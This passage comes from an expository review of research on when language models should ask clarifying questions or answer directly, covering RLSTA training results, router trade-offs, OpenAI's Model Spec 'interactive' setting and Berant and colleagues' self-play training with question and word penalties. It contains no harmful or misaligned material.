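$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reply has $n$ tokens, where $m_t$ is the $t$-th token and $m_{<t}$ is everything before it. $R_s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the starting model $\pi_0$ assigns to these tokens when given the complete request $x_{\text{full}}$ instead of the conversation. A model given only the facts about John's therapy is unlikely to mention insurance, so a reply that mentions it gets a lower $R_s$.

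The bonus never exceeds 0.125, so a wrong reply always scores below a correct one. It also gives GRPO a training signal when all eight replies are wrong, because replies score higher when they resemble what the model would say given all the facts at once.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent correct, were:

| Training | Maths, facts added | Code, facts added | Maths, facts corrected |
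|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 31.2 | 66.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.0 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| DPO | 63.3 | 31.2 | 52.2 |
| GRPO without the anchor | 80.3 | 33.6 | 83.6 |
| RLSTA | 85.7 | 35.0 | 82.2 |

Across the four models in the main comparison, GRPO without the anchor raised the average of these three scores by 7.5 to 11.9 points, and the anchor added another 1.7 to 5.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewarding correct last replies in conversations that had gone wrong. The anchor may matter more when no program can check the answer. In one experiment, a version trained on the bonus alone did about as well as the full method.

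Training in sequence worked fairly well with RLSTA, which was applied after the models' ordinary fine-tuning and used only 500 or 600 conversations per model. Single-turn maths accuracy changed by between −0.9% and +3.3% in relative terms, except in a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 78.2% to 75.4%. The same model's accuracy in maths conversations rose from 44.3% to 65.4%.

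Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested CollabLLM in that experiment, and it scored 43.3% in the maths conversations, slightly below the untrained model. But the simulated user supplied every fact without being asked, so asking questions could not improve CollabLLM's score.

RLSTA doesn't teach a model to ask or wait, as its designers acknowledge. After the fourth snowball message, a model trained this way would probably still answer 3 hours, but it should be more likely to drop that answer when the user mentions the melting. The ability to revise an answer also helps when the model had no reason to wait, such as when a user gives a full set of figures and later corrects one.

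Answering and waiting for information may be compatible skills. Across four tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RLSTA kept an average of 74.4% of its single-turn performance in conversation. With RLAAR, which rewards abstaining, it kept 76.4%. When the researchers told the RLSTA model to abstain if it lacked information, it kept 77.3%. The comparison slightly favours RLAAR because its training included programming problems and RLSTA's did not.

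### Separate weights for answering and asking

None of the studies described so far compares separate models with one mixed model on clarification. Liu, Qian and colleagues trained separate models for tool calls, but they did not train a mixed model or a router. Their multi-turn model was the worst of the three in conversation, so a router that sent conversations to it would have lowered the score.

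Khebour and Krishnaswamy's BACE comes closest, because it has a separate component that chooses between asking and answering, much like a router. But a router for ordinary chat wouldn't have BACE's list of the remaining objects.

How accurate a router would need to be depends on how much a mixed model gives up. Suppose that weights trained to answer at once succeed on 90% of complete requests and 40% of incomplete ones, that weights trained to ask succeed on 80% and 70%, and that a mixed model manages 87% and 65%. If half of the requests are incomplete and the router is right with probability $\rho$ on both kinds, the separate weights succeed on average with probability

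$$0.6 + 0.2\rho.$$

The mixed model averages 76%, so the router is worth having only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Li, Wu and Meng's CIGAsk suggests that this is hard. Judging by how often its Qwen model asked about ambiguous and clear requests, it would route about 81% of an even mix of the two correctly.

A router's early mistakes can also affect later turns. If it chooses the answering weights at the start and switches to the asking weights two turns later, the first wrong guess is still in the conversation, and the asking weights may build on it. A fair experiment would start both arrangements from the same model, train them on the same examples, and score whole conversations that include the router's errors.

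## Can an explicit signal tell the model which behaviour is wanted?

A router must choose the right behaviour from the text of a conversation. The application that sends the text often has information missing from it, such as whether anyone is there to answer a question. The application can pass this information to the model through a context signal, an explicit input that indicates whether questions are welcome. The signal could be an on-off setting, a sentence in the instructions or a number for how undesirable it is to ask a question.

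### Why the message may not be enough

Suppose the question about who played Santa comes half the time from a person in a chat and half the time from a script that fills in a spreadsheet and can't reply. A guess is worth 0.7 in both cases. A clarifying question is worth 0.9 in the chat, after subtracting the burden on the user, and 0 with the script.

| Policy | Chat | Script | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
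| Always guess | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Always ask | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ask in the chat, guess in the script | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

A model can follow the last policy only if it knows the setting. When the two messages are identical, the model has to ask with the same probability in both settings, so any mixture of guessing and asking averages between 0.45 and 0.70. More training data, a larger model or a reward for the whole conversation can't make the model follow the last policy, because the input doesn't identify the setting.

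Preference training has the same limit. If annotators always prefer the question in chats and the guess in scripts, a reward model given only the message gets conflicting labels for the same pair of replies, half favouring each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its best fit is to give both replies the same score. If the prompt also includes the setting, the reward model can learn to score the question higher in chats and the guess higher in scripts.

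How much a signal helps depends on the mix of requests. If a share $c$ of them comes from chats, telling the model the setting raises the average by the smaller of $0.2c$ and $0.7(1-c)$. The gain is 0.10 at an even mix and peaks at about 0.16 when 78% of requests come from chats. It is zero when all requests come from one setting, so a developer whose only product is a chat window can train for chat without a signal.

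A signal is also unnecessary if one behaviour is best everywhere. If the person in the chat would notice a wrong guess and could correct it with a burden of 0.2, a guess there is worth $1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.94$, more than a question. The model could then guess in both settings. But someone who asks who played Santa may not realise that the answer is about the wrong film, so the signal matters most when mistakes are hard to spot.

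### OpenAI's "interactive" setting

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, included a setting called `interactive` that developers building on those models would be able to attach to their messages. The default, `true`, called for a conversational style with clarifying questions, while `false` called for only the requested content.

The application set a true-or-false value for whether the setting was interactive, so the model didn't have to infer this from the conversation. When the value was true, the model was supposed to ask instead of guessing if a request was "markedly unclear". When it was false, the model's default was to go ahead without asking, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous.

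OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants help with a Valentine's Day card for their husband. The ideal reply suggests things to write about and asks for good memories from the past year, while the less desirable one is a finished card full of phrases that would suit almost any couple. If a script had sent the same request with the `interactive` setting at false, the finished card would be the better reply.

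In another example, a developer sets `interactive` to false and requests a translation of a short program from Python to JavaScript. JavaScript can run inside or outside a web browser, and reading a file requires different code in each case. In the reply that OpenAI prefers, the model assumes Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and says so in a code comment instead of asking. The comment doesn't stop the program from working, and anyone who reads the code later can see the assumption.

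Because the default is true, the signal is wrong whenever the developer of a script forgets to change it. Suppose that this happens for a share $f$ of the scripts in the Santa example, and that the model asks whenever the setting is true. Its average falls to

$$0.8 - 0.35f.$$

If developers forget to change the setting in more than about 29% of scripts, the model would do better to ignore it and always guess. With a default of false, the model would instead guess in chats whose developers forgot to change the setting. That would be a smaller loss, because a guess in a chat is still worth 0.7, while a question to a script is worth nothing.

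The setting also controlled questions, formatting and tone together, so a developer who wanted plain output but also wanted questions had to override part of it with written instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer's program can process only function calls, which are structured messages. The developer gives the model one function for answers and another for clarifying questions, and tells it to use the second when a request is ambiguous.

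All of this was still a plan in May 2024. OpenAI was building support for the setting and had not yet used the document in that form for training. It intended to give the document to the researchers and labelers who create RLHF data.

### From a setting to general guidance

Later versions rely more on the model's judgment. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version. The advice to ask clarifying questions "when necessary" had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which adds the option of guessing and stating the assumption. A separate heading still covered the difference between interactive chat and output for a program. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that models should try to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

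Both headings were guidelines, the level of instruction that is easiest to override. A developer can override a guideline without mentioning it, because the model may infer from the context that it doesn't apply. This helps when the context is informative. For example, an instruction to return only a table of names suggests that a program will read the reply and that a question would be unwelcome.

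By October 2025, the list of settings in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) no longer included `interactive` and contained only a limit on the length of replies. A setting could still be useful because, according to the same document, a model connected to a developer's application has "no way of knowing whether there exists an end user distinct from the developer", or how its replies relate to what such a user sees. This is the problem in the Santa example, and without a setting the developer has to solve it by writing an instruction.

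The October 2025 version connects clarifying questions to the harm a mistaken assumption could do. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

OpenAI's September 2025 guidance for agents that act on a user's behalf works somewhat like a signal. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent should prefer reversible actions and stay within a scope agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly, including the permitted actions and costs. A user who approves a budget in advance has already answered some of the questions the agent would otherwise ask. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described agents as "expected to fill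 in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The more an agent can do by itself, the more this guidance favours acting on a safe assumption over stopping to ask.

OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. According to the copy of its announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version has five core values, including faithfulness to human intent. It also changes some default behaviours and drops most of the detailed style guidance. The announcement covers how the model should understand what people want but gives no details about clarifying questions.

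### Stated intentions and measured behaviour

These documents describe what OpenAI wants, which can differ from what its models do. The company calls the Model Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. OpenAI says a model may fall short because its training lags behind a new version, fails to cover unusual situations, or accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with the document. A reward based only on the final answer could cause this last problem by making the model less likely to ask questions, even though the guidance encourages them.

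Alongside this explanation, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the document. The tests cover as many of its statements as possible with a small number of examples, and OpenAI reports that newer models comply better than older ones. Broad coverage helps find rules that a model breaks, but a few examples per rule can't show how much more often a model asks questions in a chat than in a script. Measuring that difference would require sending the same requests in both settings and comparing the rates.

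Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish model specs should also report how closely their models follow them. The independent evidence on clarifying questions is not encouraging. In Deng and colleagues' search test, GPT-5 asked its simulated user few or no questions in most of the cases it failed.

### Giving the model a price for each question

A numerical penalty for asking can express that a question is acceptable if it is really needed, which an on-off setting can't. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) put two penalties in the model's prompt, one for asking a question and one for each word of the final answer. They trained a single model to adapt to both, so that a developer could change its behaviour by changing the numbers.

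The model can answer directly, give several answers for different readings, or ask a clarifying question first. Its reward for a conversation is

$$R = F_1(a, a^*) - \alpha\, n_{\text{clar}} - \beta\, |o|.$$

Here $a$ is the answer the user ends up with, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $F_1$ measures their overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ for each of the model's $n_{\text{clar}}$ questions and $\beta$ for each of the $|o|$ words in its final answer. In training, $\alpha$ was 0, 2 or 20 and $\beta$ was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The largest penalty for a question was a fifth of the score for a perfect answer. At the largest $\beta$, the penalty for a 20-word answer would equal the score for a perfect answer.

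The Santa example shows how the penalties should change the model's behaviour. Suppose both films are equally likely and the model has a 30% chance of knowing the actor in either one. Giving one name takes two words, and giving both names with their years takes eight.

| Price of a question | Price per word | Guess one film | Give both answers | Ask, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 | **20** |
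| 20 | 0.1 | 14.8 | **29.2** | 9.8 |
| 20 | 5 | **5** | −10 | 0 |

The best reply to the same message is different for each combination of penalties. If the model always knew both actors, guessing would never be best under these penalties, because asking would raise the expected score by 50 points, before a penalty of at most 20.

### How self-play taught the model to use the prices

In self-play, language models produce the training conversations by talking to each other. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had the correct reading of the request, with instructions not to reveal it when answering a question and to base its final answer only on what the assistant had told it. The assistant could ask at most one question.

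Berant and colleagues repeated the following steps three times:

1. The two models hold 192 conversations about each request, with randomly chosen readings and prices.
2. The researchers discard conversations with a very poor final answer, and those in which the user ignored the assistant's answer.
3. For each request and pair of prices, they group the remaining conversations by what the assistant did, such as asking and then giving one answer. They average the rewards across the different readings and choose the best group.
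4. For each reading, they keep the conversation in that group with the highest reward.
5. They fine-tune the assistant to reproduce its own messages from those conversations, then use the new version for the next round.

The third step is meant to keep lucky guesses out of the training data. If the user happens to mean the 1947 film, answering "Edmund Gwenn" immediately gets a higher reward than asking a question first and then giving the same answer. But averaged over both films, the guess is right only half the time. Skipping the grouping and keeping the conversation with the highest reward lowered the reward after one round from 2.0 to −11.5 on ambiguous factual questions, but only from 45.8 to 44.8 on questions about financial documents.

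The second step may weaken this protection, because it removes wrong guesses before the averaging. In the first round on factual questions, 66% of the conversations had answers too poor to keep. If this step removes every guess for a reading and the average leaves that reading out, guessing will look better than it is.

The factual questions came from AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions in which annotators listed the possible readings and their answers. One question, about how many national basketball championships Louisville has, could refer to the men's or the women's team. The model had to answer from memory. The researchers used 1,776 questions for training and 382 for testing, with twice as many ambiguous questions as clear ones.

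The questions about financial documents came from PACIFIC, with 3,744 for training and 640 for testing, half of them ambiguous. Only the assistant could see the document. A question about the net carrying amount of a company's long-term debt is ambiguous, despite its precise wording, because the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. In the same conversation, the earlier messages make clear what "How about 2018?" means. The model therefore can't tell from the latest message alone whether a request is complete.

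### Did the models follow the prices?

The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before training. The untrained model received a description of the reward, the prices and several examples, and in one version it also estimated the reward of each option before choosing. The table gives the average reward over all nine combinations of prices:

| Method | Factual, ambiguous | Factual, clear | Financial, ambiguous | Financial, clear |
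|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the prices | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| Untrained, told the prices, reasons first | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Untrained, always answers directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Untrained, always asks first | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
| Trained to use the prices | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |

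The untrained model earned lower rewards when it was told the point penalties than when it was made to answer directly every time. When told the penalties, it gave several answers in 64% of the conversations about ambiguous factual questions, which greatly lowers the reward when each word loses 5 points.

Training the model to use the signal gave the best average in all four columns, but on factual questions it beat fine-tuning on direct answers by only 3 points for ambiguous questions and 0.4 for clear ones. Asking for clarification helped little there because Gemma often couldn't answer correctly under any interpretation of the question. Making the untrained model ask first raised its $F_1$ from 14.3 to 16.3 on ambiguous factual questions, and from 52.3 to 62.7 on ambiguous financial ones.

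On financial questions, the trained model beat the better of the two fixed policies by about 9 points, for both ambiguous and clear requests. Some of this gain comes from better answers, since its $F_1$ on clear questions was 8 points higher than the untrained model's when answering directly. No baseline was trained in the same way without the prices in its prompt, so the results don't show how much of the reward comes from the signal and how much from the rest of the training.

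The rates of questions and multiple answers give more direct evidence that the model used the prices. Berant and colleagues also gave the factual questions to two much stronger Google models, with the prices in the prompt but no extra training:

| Model | Asks at price 0 | Asks at price 2 | Asks at price 20 | Several answers at 0.1 per word | Several answers at 0.7 | Several answers at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
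| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% | 24.4% | 22.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions twice as often when they carried a high penalty as when they carried none. It may have treated a large number beside the word "clarification" as a request for more clarification. Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour changed in the right direction, but it still gave several answers in more than half of its replies at the highest per-word penalty. Both models had more knowledge than Gemma and their answers had higher $F_1$ scores, yet their rewards on ambiguous questions were −15.4 and −19.9, compared with 6.6 for the trained model.

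The trained model also responded sensibly to penalties not used in training. It asked fewer questions as the penalty per question rose, and gave multiple answers less often as the penalty per word rose. The rates for new penalties fell between those for the neighbouring training penalties. Because the new penalties all lay within the training range, the test doesn't show what the model would do outside that range, for example at a penalty of 50. When the researchers repeated one round of training with the smaller Gemma 2 2B on financial questions, the model asked a question 35.4% of the time at the lowest penalty and 12.2% at the highest.

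The model did less well on individual requests than these averages suggest. The researchers estimated the best behaviour for each request at each penalty, and checked whether the model changed its behaviour where it should. When the penalty per question rose from 0 to 20, the trained model made 45% of the needed changes on factual questions and 62% on financial ones. When the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5, it made only 9% and 14%. The estimates come from a limited number of conversations, so even a very good model might not match all of them. Still, the model learned how often to ask at a given penalty better than it learned which requests to ask about.

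Models may follow a description in words more easily than a numerical penalty for asking. In the LHAW tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a busy executive about harmless details much less often than it asked a supervisor about critical ones. Both the user and the importance of the details changed, so the description of the user explains only part of the difference.

### Who decides what a question costs?

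Berant and colleagues assume that the penalties for questions and long answers are already set. They suggest that a system could later infer them from a user's preferences or feedback, but they did not test this. Suitable penalties vary between people, and for the same person over the day. A user at a desk may prefer one long answer to a series of questions, but the same user in a car can't read a long answer and may prefer to talk.

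If the prompt misstates the burden that a clarifying question places on the user, the model can choose wrongly between asking and guessing. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the most likely reading of a request has a probability of 80%. If the model knows the right answer for each reading, asking improves the expected answer by 0.2. If the prompt sets the burden at 0.1 but the user is in a hurry and the real burden is 0.25, the model will ask, and the user will be 0.05 worse off than with a guess. If the prompt sets the burden at 0.25 and the real burden is 0.1, the model will guess, and the user will miss the net gain of 0.1 from a question.

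It is difficult to learn from users' behaviour how heavily to penalise questions, because a user who ignores a question may be busy, may not know the answer, or may think the question is pointless. Only the first reason suggests a higher penalty for questions in general. A direct control, such as an "ask me first" switch, avoids the guesswork, but people have to know about it and remember to change it.

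### Why the model still has to notice what is missing

Neither the setting nor the penalty for asking a question indicates whether a particular request is complete. After the fourth snowball message, a model may have signals that it is in a chat and that questions carry a low penalty, and still answer "3 hours".

A signal can even be useless without the ability to recognise incomplete requests. Suppose that half of all requests come from chats and half from scripts, and that 23% in each group are underspecified, with a likeliest reading that is right 70% of the time. A question has a burden of 0.1 in a chat and is worth nothing in a script. If the model always answers correctly once it knows the reading, the best average it can reach is:

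| | Doesn't know the setting | Knows the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognise incomplete requests | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Recognises incomplete requests | 0.931 | 0.954 |

If a signal indicates a chat but the model can't identify incomplete requests, it has to ask about every request or none. Always asking scores 0.9 and always answering scores 0.931, so the model always answers and the signal changes nothing. A model that can identify incomplete requests but has no signal for the setting also always answers, because those requests might come from a script. The signal alone helps only when more than a third of requests are incomplete.

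The trained Gemma model had only part of this ability. It asked for clarification on 40% of the ambiguous factual questions and 26% of the clear ones, and on 43% of the ambiguous financial questions and 21% of the clear ones. Some of its requests for clarification on clear questions did not lower its reward, because a third of the conversations had no penalty for asking. A real user would probably still have found them annoying.

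### Warning the model that facts will arrive gradually

A developer could also use the signal to describe how information will arrive. For example, the developer could write in the system prompt, the set of instructions placed before the conversation, that the user will reveal the task over several messages. Unlike a price, this would help with the fourth snowball message, because it would give the model a reason to treat 3 hours as provisional even if it had never considered melting.

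Laban and Hayashi's models received no such warning in the main experiment. Some related experiments told a model what to do instead of what to expect. An instruction to abstain when facts were missing slightly improved the RLSTA-trained model's results in conversation. Ning and colleagues' requirement to look for gaps first led to more useful questions, but also more unnecessary ones. A general warning might similarly reduce early guesses and increase unnecessary waiting.

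The warning also doesn't indicate when the model should stop waiting. After the fifth snowball message, the model has every fact, but the warning that more may follow is still in the prompt. If it waits once more in Laban and Hayashi's test, the conversation ends and it scores zero. An application could solve this with a second signal, such as a button that the user presses after describing the whole task. The model could collect facts and ask about gaps until it receives that signal, then answer.

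To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would need to test the same models with and without it, both on conversations that reveal a task gradually and on complete requests. A warning that improves results in gradual conversations could easily delay answers to complete requests, especially if a developer puts it in the system prompt of an application where most users state everything at once.
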